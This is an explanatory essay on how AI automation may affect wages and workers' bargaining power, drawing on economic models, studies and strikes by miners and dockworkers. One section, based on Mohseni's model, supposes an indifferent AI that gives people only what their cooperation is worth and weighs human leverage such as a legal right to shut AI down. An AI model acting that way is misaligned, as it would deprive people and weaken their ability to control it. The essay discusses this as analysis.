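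Differences in stakes may last longer than either. An employer might accept 90% success on one task but insist on 99% on another where mistakes are dangerous. If AI now succeeds 70% of the time on both, it would reach the second standard almost seven years after the first at the pace of improvement in the graded answers, or a little over two years after it at METR's faster pace. Mertens and colleagues regard their projections as an upper limit, since computing may become too expensive to keep scaling up. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. If that speedup spread across the industry, it would halve both gaps.

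Differences in AI use among employers are still growing, as they usually do early in an S-curve of adoption. In late 2023, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services ranged from 3 to 5% across firm sizes. By September 2025, it ranged from 7 to 13%. A bookkeeper at a small firm may therefore keep their bargaining power several years longer than one at a large firm, unless the large firm's cheaper service takes the small firm's customers.

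Studies of AI capability mostly leave out physical work and work that involves dealing with people. GPT-4 excluded 37% of O\*NET tasks, many of them physical, before grading began, and the grading left out work that depends on a long exchange with another person. METR and OpenAI tested work done on a computer. None of the studies measured whether customers would rather deal with a human. The 69% success rate in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest of any field, therefore applies only to the part of the job that a model can do in writing, not to physical repairs such as fixing a boiler.

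## What happens to pay when only some tasks still need people?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that the remaining tenth might expand to fill the week and pay better than the old job did, or employers might need far fewer people. Much depends on whether doing more of the automated work can make up for doing less of the human work.

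### When one task holds up another

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use two things when the relative price changes by 1%. It is zero for left and right shoes and very large for two brands of the same gasoline. The exponent of 5.46 in the formula for tractor and horse work was one such elasticity. When the elasticity between two tasks is below one, the scarcer task is a *bottleneck*, because more of the other soon adds almost nothing.

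Suppose a firm surveys houses. Inspectors visit each house and writers produce the reports. A better report can't do much to make up for a hasty inspection, so the elasticity is 0.5, which corresponds to this formula:

surveys = 2 × inspections × reports ÷ (inspections + reports)

At first the firm has one unit each of inspections and reports, and inspectors and writers each get half the income. AI then takes over the reports and produces ten times as many, and later a hundred times as many, while the number of inspections stays the same. The table shows the results if the price of a survey doesn't change and inspectors earn what one more inspection adds to income. It also shows the results with an elasticity of 2.

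| Elasticity | Reports | Surveys | Inspectors' pay (start = 100) | Inspectors' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 331 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.0 | 392 | 99% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 4.3 | 208 | 24% |
| 2 | 100 | 30.3 | 550 | 9% |

Inspectors' pay rises in both cases, and eventually rises more with the higher elasticity because the firm produces much more. But the firm also depends on its inspectors much less when the elasticity is higher. If every inspector left, the firm couldn't produce any surveys with an elasticity of 0.5, but it would lose only about 17% of its output with an elasticity of 2 and a hundred units of reports.

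Assuming a steady price overstates the inspectors' pay, because a town has a limited number of houses for sale and a firm that wants to sell twice as many surveys must charge less for them. Suppose a 1% price cut raises sales by 0.5%. In the first case, the inspectors' pay stays at 100 however plentiful reports become, because the falling price cancels the whole gain. In the second case, it falls by 89% when reports become ten times as plentiful. Automating one task raises pay in the other only if demand responds to price more strongly than the firm can substitute between the tasks.

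Demand's response to lower prices can change over time. Albrecht describes the economist James Bessen's finding that power looms reduced the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet textile employment rose for decades because people bought so much more cloth as it got cheaper. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced employment. Employment in the steel and car industries followed the same pattern.

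### When a job is only as good as its worst task

In some jobs, a failure at one task ruins the rest. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise workers' income even though machines do part of their job.

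*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas, divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, so each task gets *h/n* hours. Once machines do *k* of the tasks, each remaining task gets *h/(n − k)* hours.

For example, a worker might split a 40-hour week evenly across ten tasks. If the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it and equals 1 at four hours, then output, the product of the ten qualities, starts at 1. If machines take over five tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend eight hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality and raises output to 2⁵, or 32.

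As the worker gets better at the remaining tasks, a machine must reach a higher quality for automation to increase output. If we ignore the machine's cost and the wage, automating the first task increases output once the machine reaches 39% of the worker's original quality. The machine must reach 82% of that quality for the sixth task and two and a half times that quality for the ninth. For the last task, it must reach ten times the original quality, because the worker now spends all week on that task.

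Real jobs are surely less favorable to workers than this, because spending ten times as long on a negotiation doesn't make someone negotiate ten times as well. If extra time can at most double the quality of the work, the machine can take over the last task once it is twice as good as the worker originally was.

The wage also gives the employer a reason to automate the final tasks together. Suppose two tasks are left, the worker costs $100,000 a year, and automating each task costs $51,000 a year. Leaving quality aside, automating one task saves no wages because the firm still needs the worker. Automating both costs $2,000 more than it saves. If the price falls to $49,000 per task, automating both saves $2,000, so the firm goes from automating neither to both. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

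Imas and his coauthor therefore worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants' tasks are more exposed to language models. A long-haul driver has one main task, and automating it saves the whole wage. One reader of their essay saw a warning for consultants too: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Gans is less certain about pay near that point, because the worker's contribution may still be growing in value while the employer's alternative to keeping the worker is also improving.

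### How neighboring steps go together

People may lose a task even while they are still better at it than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result. If checking one attempt takes *t* minutes and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q₁*, *q₂* and so on, the expected time is:

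time for a chain = t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × …)

Suppose an accountant collects figures, matches them to invoices and drafts a summary. The first and last steps take an hour each by hand, and AI always gets them right. Matching takes the accountant nine minutes. Instructing AI and checking its work takes ten minutes, whether it does one step or all three, so using AI for the matching alone would take longer than doing it by hand, even if AI never made a mistake.

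If the accountant does the matching and AI does the other two steps, the job takes 10 + 9 + 10 = 29 minutes of the accountant's time. If AI does all three and gets the matching right 90% of the time, it takes 11 minutes. Handing over the whole chain saves time as long as AI succeeds at the matching more than about 35% of the time. (This assumes that the accountant can spot a matching error by looking at the summary, which is optimistic.)

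Task variety therefore protects people better when the hard steps are scattered among the easy ones. In the paper's example, a step takes five minutes by hand and one minute to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds at the hard half only one time in ten. A ten-step job takes 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 if the easy ones come first, because AI can then do all five in a single chain that a person manages only once. Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing, in which much of the preparation forms one block, with tutoring, in which a teacher keeps stopping to find out what the student has misunderstood.

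To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's task lists with records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. As predicted, the steps that people give to AI tend to be next to one another. Among occupations with the same overall exposure to AI, those whose exposed steps are more scattered use it less. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighboring steps. The evidence is suggestive, since a language model guessed the order of steps in each occupation. The patterns held under ten other ways of asking it, but the researchers do not claim that the patterns are causal.

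### If no human tasks are left

All these gains depend on some task still needing a person. Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) finds that automating some steps of a complex task increases demand for people to do the rest, while automating every step reduces it. How long people can benefit therefore depends partly on whether task complexity has a limit.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared two possibilities in a 2024 paper, which *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes. If tasks can be endlessly complex, AI keeps advancing but some tasks always remain for people. If complexity has a limit, AI reaches the most complex task in finite time, and labor's share of income collapses. One reason to expect a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power.

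It may be impossible to tell whether task complexity has an upper limit until AI can do almost every task. Suppose that in one world the share of tasks more complex than level *c* is 1/*c*, with no upper limit, and that in another the same distribution stops at 1,000. When AI reaches level 10, people have 10% of tasks left in the first world and 9.9% in the second. At level 100 they have 1% and 0.9%, and at level 1,000 they have 0.1% and none.

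New occupations won't necessarily protect pay either. The essay quotes an argument that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it. If AI can do each of those, it may be able to do the new job from the start. The essay adds that even if human tasks never run out, high wages for them give companies a reason to automate them.

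*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) includes a version of this incentive, with machines that improve at a task by collecting data on it. In the model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital flows toward tasks with little data, so machines improve at what they do badly and eventually automate everything. The share of tasks done by people shrinks slowly, as a power of time, for example from 40% after ten years to 20% after twenty and 10% after forty.

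Slow automation does not guarantee rising pay. When capital can accumulate, the model in *Data-Driven Automation* produces explosive growth but stagnant wages in the long run. The table for the surveying firm showed income shifting toward the scarce human task, which economists call the Baumol effect. In the model, the spread of machines into new tasks outweighs this effect, so capital's share of income grows.

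Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. With enough of these jobs, labor could stay scarce and wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. But society would give up a growing fraction of what it could have produced.

### Pay tied to the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would earn if computing power kept growing and AI could do every task given enough of it. Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth eventually stops, from supplementary work, without which it can continue. Restrepo suggests energy, food and science as bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality and academic economics as supplementary.

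Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, the amount of that work would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it became worth diverting computing from other uses to do it. In the survey example, the scarcity of inspections would raise inspectors' pay until inspections became so expensive that it was worth building a robot to replace the inspectors.

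People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but what they add to output changes. When all work is bottleneck work, the economy approaches:

output = A × (machine computing + computing that human work saves)

wage = A × computing needed to replace the worker

Here *A* is the output that one more unit of computing produces. If replacing an hour of a paralegal's work takes computing worth $40 in another use, an employer will pay the paralegal about $40. The worker is no longer a bottleneck, and in a strike the economy would lose only the computing needed to replace the strikers.

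People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise companies would automate that work too. Restrepo argues that people keep this work because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify the computing needed to automate it.

Labor's share of income falls toward zero in the model because computing grows and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, 80,000 times as many as the computers. If computing power doubled every year, it would match the brains' total in about 16 years, and labor's share could then be at most half. If AI can replace a person with a hundredth of the computing a brain uses, this would happen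 almost seven years sooner.

More hopefully, the same model implies that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a place without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages there. This argument requires labor and computing to be the only scarce resources. If the workers also need scarce land and electricity, they have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and shows that wages plus income from land would rise in any case, but workers who rent would not receive the land income.

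Even if total wages rise, some people's wages can fall sharply. When computing power is the main constraint on automation, companies automate tasks gradually and each worker's pay changes smoothly. But if the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a discovery can let AI do the last of a worker's tasks that still needed a person. If a paralegal earned $70 an hour because only people could do the job, that pay would immediately drop to $40.

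AI now looks closer to a mixture of the two. The price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly, partly because better algorithms need less computing. In Restrepo's formula, each such improvement lowers the wage unless the value of computing rises enough to offset it. Restrepo assumes that algorithms eventually stop improving, so wages in his model settle at some positive level, which may or may not be enough to live on.

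### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less other output by doing it than anyone else would. A person can have one even if a machine is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can complete either 100 reports or 20 inspections in an hour, while a person can complete one of either. Each inspection takes machine time that could have produced five reports, but human time that could have produced only one. The person should therefore do inspections, and the machine should spend more of its time on reports.

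If the machine rents for $1,000 an hour, an inspection by machine costs $50, so the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, an inspection costs $1, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. The comparative advantage doesn't change, because an inspection still takes the machine as long as five reports.

An hour's pay still buys five reports, because a report now costs 20 cents instead of $10. But apartments probably haven't become fifty times cheaper, so an hour's pay probably covers less rent than it did. Comparative advantage ensures that there is some wage at which it makes sense to hire a person, but not that the wage covers rent and food, just as a horse could have a comparative advantage in hauling without earning enough to cover its feed.

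Restrepo points out that if machines can do far more work than people, they needn't specialize and leave whole fields to people, although Ricardo's theory of trade is sometimes taken to mean that they will. When a very large country trades with a very small one, the large country usually makes both goods itself, and its own costs set the price. In the same way, machines could work in every field, and their costs would set the price of that work even when people do it.

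### Where displaced workers go

The examples so far assume that the number of people doing the remaining human work stays fixed. But the writers who lost their jobs at the surveying firm might retrain as inspectors. If customers respond weakly to lower prices, as in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of inspectors cuts each one's pay to a quarter, so all the inspectors together earn half as much as before. This *crowding* can cancel out the gains from doing a bottleneck task.

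How many workers crowd into the remaining work depends on how hard it is to learn, which is why accounting clerks' pay rose while inventory clerks' pay fell. According to Autor and Thompson, losing tasks reduces demand for workers, which lowers both pay and employment. Losing the tasks that require expertise also increases the supply of people who qualify, so pay falls but employment rises.

In *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the effect of automating a task on pay depends on the other tasks in the job. Proofreading, for example, is a simple chore for a professor but a specialized skill for an editorial assistant, so automating it would make the professor's remaining work more expert on average and the assistant's less so.

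Pay also depends on the order in which machines take over tasks. Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, which opened them to more people. The company now plans to replace more than half a million of those jobs with robots. Autor and Thompson suggest that the remaining jobs, though fewer, may become more technical and better paid.

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) shows that even two people with the same job can fare differently. Suppose two clerks each spend half the day on records and half with customers. One produces $40 an hour on records and $20 with customers, and the other does the reverse, so both earn $30 an hour. If AI takes over the records, both clerks spend the whole day with customers. The first then produces only $20 an hour and leaves for a different job that pays $25,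 while the second clerk's pay rises to $40.

Average pay in the occupation has risen by a third, although half of the original clerks had to take a pay cut. Someone who tracked only the occupation's average pay, and not the original clerks, would conclude that AI had been good for its workers.

Freund and Mann estimated how common this might be by grouping about 19,000 tasks into 38 types and inferring people's skills from their job histories. In their simulation of automation by language models, people who were especially good at processing information leave office jobs and lose the most. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and gain. The people who gain the most move into office jobs from other work. They already had the other skills these jobs require, but the need to process information had held them back.

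This is a model of what could happen rather than a record of what has, and the newcomers' gains depend on the jobs remaining intact. Only 2% of occupations in the data have one task that takes up more than half the time, so automating any single task would leave most jobs with at least half their work. But employers may not keep the remaining tasks together. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that they can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. For instance, a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI might no longer need a junior to write the first draft.

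### Work that customers want a person to do

Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. If customers still want a person, some work could stay human no matter how good machines become. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* gives the example of pianists. The player piano dates from 1895, but hotels still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that can take orders and payments since 2013, and there are still 1.9 million waiters.

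These numbers are less reassuring than they seem. One reader of the EIG article calculated that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900 while the population has grown more than four and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Movie theaters also employed musicians until films came with recorded sound. People's liking for live music didn't save those jobs, because audiences had come for the film.

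Albrecht uses this kind of demand to put a floor under labor's share of income. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy almost completely. If the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, teaching and live performance, and at least 30% of that spending pays for human labor, then:

labor share ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are assumptions. If only 5% of spending went to such things and labor made up 20% of their cost, the floor would be 1%. A care home could reduce labor's share of its costs by automating its kitchen, laundry and accounts, even if it kept all its nurses.

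Even a labor share of 4.5% would be a very large drop from the 52.7% that American workers received in the third quarter of 2026, though the comparison is rough because the 52.7% covers business output rather than all spending. To keep total pay the same, the economy would have to become nearly twelve times as large, which would take about 83 years at 3% annual growth and about 26 at 10%. If the labor share fell to 4.5% sooner than that, workers as a group would be poorer for a while, although cheaper goods would offset some of the loss.

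Albrecht has two reasons for thinking that the 15% will hold up. First, people spend more on services as they get richer, and one study attributes over three-quarters of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Second, in experiments by Imas, learning that other people could not buy an identical product roughly doubled what participants would pay for it. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of a human-made artwork and 21% to that of an AI-made one.

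The experiments show that people value human work differently, but the difference is modest next to the likely gap in cost. Exclusivity raises the value of the human piece relative to the AI piece by about 19% (1.44 ÷ 1.21). That could sway a buyer choosing between two pictures at similar prices, but it wouldn't do much for a human artist whose picture costs a hundred times as much. It is also unclear whether a preference about artworks carries over to nursing or teaching.

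The economist Philip Trammell takes up the longer-term question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell starts with the best case for labor. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human work, and suppose people's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

In this formula, machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But each additional machine-made good adds less than the last, while human work stays scarce. With *L* fixed at 1, labor's share of spending is about 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 10. A mild taste for human work can therefore give labor nearly all the income if machine-made goods become abundant and nothing else is scarce.

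Trammell thinks human work probably won't be the only scarce thing, since beaches, uncrowded roads and historical artifacts will also stay in limited supply. Armies, lawyers and advertisers compete with their rivals, so they want more machines however many they already have. Some people would spend almost without limit on living longer or on philanthropy. If nine other things were as scarce and as desirable as human work, labor would get about a tenth of the spending on all ten, even if ordinary machine-made goods were practically free.

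New products could reduce labor's share further. As Albrecht recounts, Trammell compares human work to original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20% as diet sodas, energy drinks and other drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it. Albrecht replies that for labor's share to reach zero, new machine-made products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once. That is true, but a fall from 15% of spending to 3% would require a much smaller shift.

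Time may be the most serious limit. Watching a live performance takes an evening, and if machines can offer a much better evening, people may not go even when the ticket is free. Trammell notes that people already pay for a driverless taxi when they could have one with a driver. This argument is stronger for entertainment than for care. Someone who needs help getting dressed doesn't give up a better use of their time by having a person help, though they may come to prefer a robot for privacy.

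The potential size of the human sector therefore depends on what belongs in it. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in those industries make up less than 0.6%. Health care makes up 18%, but much of that pays for drugs, equipment and tests, and many patients would accept a machine for the parts of their care that don't involve comfort or trust.

Crowding could be especially severe in this sector. Concert pianists and surgeons need years of training, but in many other jobs customers would mainly be paying for a human worker, and every displaced worker meets that requirement. A café whose customers want a person to serve them could choose among all the people AI had put out of work, so it would have little reason to pay high wages.

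## When does being needed give workers bargaining power?

A café that needs waiters can still pay them little if each one is easy to replace. To work out how much being needed adds to workers' pay, economists often use a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for predicting the terms of a deal.

### How a threat to automate lowers pay

Suppose a worker's output is worth $100,000 a year to a firm. If talks fail, the worker can get $40,000 elsewhere, and the firm gets nothing from the job. Any wage between those two amounts leaves both sides better off than no deal. Nash's rule picks the wage that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

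(wage − $40,000) × ($100,000 − wage)

The answer is $70,000, which splits the $60,000 gain evenly. Economists also allow for uneven splits by giving the worker a weight *b* between 0 and 1, which stands for advantages such as patience or a strong union. The wage is then:

wage = worker's outside option + *b* × (value of output − worker's outside option − firm's outside option)

Now suppose an AI system could do the job badly and earn the firm $30,000 a year after costs. The firm still prefers the worker, but it would lose less if the worker left. The table shows what happens as AI improves, when *b* is one half.

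| What AI alone would earn the firm | Gain from agreeing | Wage | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| $65,000 | None | No deal | $65,000 |

Across the first three rows, the worker keeps the job and produces the same amount, but the wage falls by more than a third. Someone tracking only employment would see no change until the last row.

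Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built this effect into a model of the American labor market in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*. If a firm and a worker fail to agree, the firm is left with a vacancy, and it can try to fill the position again or automate it later. Leduc and Liu estimate that firms automate a little under 10% of unfilled positions each quarter. The option to automate makes a vacancy more valuable, so the firm can hold out for a lower wage. It also gives firms a reason to create more positions, because a position they can't fill may still be worth automating. Employment can therefore rise while pay lags behind productivity.

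Workers usually have the most bargaining power in a boom, when replacements are hard to find. But in the model, automation is also most profitable in a boom, so the threat of automation is strongest when workers would otherwise get their biggest raises.

The industry data Leduc and Liu examined fit this account. When computing equipment became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in industries more exposed to automation, but real wages also fell more. The pattern held after they allowed for union membership and how easily firms could move work abroad. Byambasuren found that, where unions were weaker in German manufacturing, exposure to robots gave employers more power over workers who did routine tasks.

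AI may be having a similar effect. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that economists at Apollo, an investment firm, found that real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. The threat of automation would explain this, but so would AI actually taking over some of the work, or a slump in technology hiring that had little to do with AI. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether pay also lagged at firms that could have automated but didn't.

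### When a group can push up its own pay

Workers who bargain together can ask for more than any of them could get alone, but the higher wage may cost some of them their jobs. The economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out when few jobs would be lost. A group is in a strong position if:

- employers can't easily replace it with machines or other workers;
- customers keep buying when the product becomes more expensive;
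- the things employers would use instead are in short supply, so their price rises as employers buy more of them;
- the group's pay is a small part of the total cost.

Marshall's example was plasterers. Their wages are a small part of the price of a house, so a builder might give them a large raise rather than leave the house unfinished.

Hicks found that the last condition holds only if customers can switch away from the product more easily than employers can switch away from the workers. To see why, let *s* be the group's share of costs, σ the elasticity of substitution between the group and everything else, and η the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. If the other inputs are available at a steady price, a 1% raise reduces the group's employment by this percentage:

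(1 − *s*) × σ + *s* × η

The next table gives the approximate job losses from a 10% raise when η is 1.

| How easily employers can replace the group | Group is 5% of costs | Group is 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.2) | 2.4% | 6% |
| Easily (σ = 3) | 29% | 20% |

In the top row, the small group can win a raise without losing much. If AI learns to do the group's task, the group moves to the bottom row and becomes the more vulnerable one, because the employer can replace it without changing much else. A small team of specialists could therefore go from unusually strong bargaining power to unusually weak, while its share of costs stays the same.

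The condition about supply may give workers some temporary protection. If every employer tries to replace people at once and chips or electricity run short, AI will cost more to use until suppliers catch up.

### When AI or its owners need people

Marshall's conditions apply to one group of workers within an economy. Mohseni asks a similar question about humanity as a whole: how heavily must AI depend on people if trade alone is to leave them at least as well off as they were before AI?

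The answer depends on two quantities. AI's *independence* is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. For example, the surveying firm with a high elasticity and a hundred units of AI reports would lose about 17% of its output if its inspectors left, so its independence from them is 0.83. The other quantity is the share of all resources that people need in order to live as well as before. This can be well below 100%, because AI makes resources more productive in people's hands as well. In Mohseni's formula, people's well-being is:

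1 − e^(−*sx*)

Here *x* is people's share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are (a different *s* from the one in Hicks's formula). Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1. If AI raises *s* to 5, they need only one fifth of the resources.

An AI that doesn't care about people will give up no more than their cooperation adds. Trade can therefore protect them only if:

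independence < 1 − share people need

If keeping people and their infrastructure working takes a larger share than this, the condition uses the larger share. When people need one fifth of output, the limit on independence is 0.8. At an independence of 0.6, AI could produce 60 units alone or 100 with people's help, so it could give them 20 and still have more than it could produce alone. At 0.9, it could produce 90 alone, so it would refuse a deal that left it with 80.

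The AI's capability affects this limit only to the extent that it makes the AI more independent of people. An AI that produces a thousand times as much but is no more independent gains a thousand times as much from people's help, but it also gives up a thousand times as much when it hands over a fifth of its resources.

Staying below the limit makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. The table below applies Nash's rule to Mohseni's model with equal bargaining power. It assumes that people would lose half of their pre-AI well-being if cooperation broke down, and that keeping them working takes only 5% of resources.

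| AI's independence | Most that AI would give up | Share people get | Their well-being (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 36% | 132 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 111 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 17% | 92 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 13% | 77 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 56 |

People drop below their old standard of living at an independence of about 0.63, well before the limit of 0.8. If AI had all the bargaining power, it would offer them about 8% of resources even if it couldn't produce anything without them, because 8% is enough to make accepting better than a breakdown. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions and found that a good deal was possible in 62% of them, but that people got one in only 37%. (Those percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not probabilities.)

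People can also have leverage because of the damage they could do, through strikes, lawsuits, boycotts or sabotage. Mohseni adds this to the value of their help:

share people need < (1 − independence) + cost they can impose, as a fraction of AI's output

Suppose AI's independence is 0.9 and people can impose losses of 30 units on an AI that produces 100. Their leverage is then 40%, twice the 20% they need. If AI's output grows to 1,000 units but those losses stay at 30, their leverage falls to 13%. A legal right to shut AI down would hold up better than a boycott, because the loss from a shutdown grows with AI's output. But an agreement that relied entirely on such threats would be deterrence, since AI would be better off without people.

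The model still applies if AI remains a tool with no desires of its own. The other party is then whoever owns or controls the AI, and independence measures how much the owners could produce if everyone else stopped cooperating. Competition between owners would help people, because owners would bid for their cooperation, but no owner would bid more than that cooperation was worth. At an independence of 0.95, even perfect competition would leave people with at most 5% of output.

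The result depends on several assumptions. Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. AI might not become more independent if new tasks keep appearing that only people can do. The share of resources people need also matters a great deal. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in people's hands, people would need only 1% of them, and trade could protect people up to an AI independence of 0.99. Finally, people end up worse off than before only if they lose something when bargaining fails. An AI that outbid them for land and electricity would make them worse off, even if it never threatened anyone.

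The model also makes an assumption that favors workers. It mostly treats people as a single party that could withdraw all its cooperation at once, though no one has ever organized a strike of all people.

### Why interchangeable suppliers get so little

Suppose a data center needs one crew of electricians to stay open and would lose $1 million a day without one. Two crews are available, and each could earn $5,000 a day elsewhere. If one asks for $100,000 a day, the other can ask for $90,000, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $5,000. The potential $1 million loss doesn't affect the price, because the data center can hire the other crew if one refuses.

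Mohseni proves that the same holds for any number of identical suppliers greater than one: each gets only its outside option.

The proof assumes that any one supplier could do all the work. If the data center needs both crews, neither can undercut the other, and either could shut it down. This is one way to explain why low unemployment gives workers without a union more bargaining power. Employers then have few other people to hire, so each worker is harder to replace.

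Workers can also create a chokepoint by acting together. In the surveying firm with an independence of 0.83, inspectors who bargain separately are paid for each inspection what one more would add to the firm's income, and together they receive 9% of that income. If they could all leave at once, the firm would lose 17% of its income, so they could ask for up to that much. A union could therefore raise their share by up to 8 percentage points without any improvement in their skills.

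Variety among tasks makes this sort of organizing harder. In a plant with ten essential tasks and ten workers on each, any of the ten groups could stop production, so each can help the others in a dispute. If AI then takes over seven of the tasks, the thirty remaining workers can still stop the plant, but the seventy who have left can't help them. The thirty have little reason to share what they win with the seventy, and if they worry about being replaced next, they may prefer to use their leverage to protect their own jobs.

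In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls something AI needs. That group stays better off than before AI until AI's independence passes 0.92, even if AI has no goodwill toward people. Everyone else depends heavily on the goodwill of AI or its owners by the time independence reaches 0.5. The two groups differ because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Both assumptions seem plausible for workers whom employers can easily replace. The small group could be the owners of chip factories rather than workers.

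### Coal miners and the switch to oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal miners once had strong bargaining power because of the way coal traveled. It left the mines along a small number of railway lines and passed through a few ports. These chokepoints let a fairly small number of miners, railway workers and dockers cut off a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. Mitchell says this power helped workers win political rights as well as better pay.

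Oil offered fewer such opportunities. It took fewer people to produce, and they worked above ground where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railway crews did for coal, and a tanker could change course if workers closed a port. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

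British miners' leverage fell much faster than the country's need for coal. In the winter of 1973–74 they banned overtime and then went on strike. The government put industry on a three-day week to save electricity, called an election and lost office. In 1984 the miners struck again, stayed out for almost a year and won nothing, although coal still produced most of Britain's electricity. Britain could manage without the strikers this time because power stations had built up large stockpiles and could burn more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire went on working.

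Mitchell's account can make the type of fuel seem more decisive than it was. Oil workers in Iran, for example, went on strike in 1978 and helped bring down the shah. Whether workers can stop the flow of fuel depends on how many other routes it can take and how well the workers organize, and both can change while the fuel stays the same.

In these terms AI is more like oil than coal. A company can move computing from one data center to another much faster than a tanker can change ports, so a strike at one data center would interrupt very little. Workers at one of the few factories that make the most advanced chips could do far more damage. Customers would still have some time to prepare, because the chips already in use would keep working.

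### Dockworkers and the right to refuse machines

American dockworkers still control a chokepoint. In October 2024 a strike by about 45,000 members of one union closed ports from Maine to Texas. JPMorgan analysts estimated that it could cost the economy as much as $5 billion a day, or roughly $110,000 for each striker. The strike ended after three days, when the employers offered raises of 62% over six years. The contract members approved in February 2025 also kept a ban on fully automated terminals and tied some new equipment to new jobs. It lasts until September 2030.

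Dockworkers meet nearly all of Marshall's conditions. Their wages are a tiny part of the price of the goods in a container, and importers on the East Coast have few good alternatives to its ports. Technology that could replace them exists, so they meet the condition about replacement only because their contract forbids employers to use it. In the formula, that ban keeps σ low. Shops and factories, rather than the port employers, would also have borne much of the $5 billion, which gave outsiders a reason to press for a quick settlement.

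The West Coast union used its leverage differently, agreeing in 1960 to let employers mechanize in return for about $29 million, which paid for early retirement and protected its registered members from layoffs. Shipping containers then eliminated most of the work of loading cargo by hand. In 2008 the union accepted automated terminals, and employers have since built several in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Its members remained very well paid, but there were far fewer jobs for newcomers.

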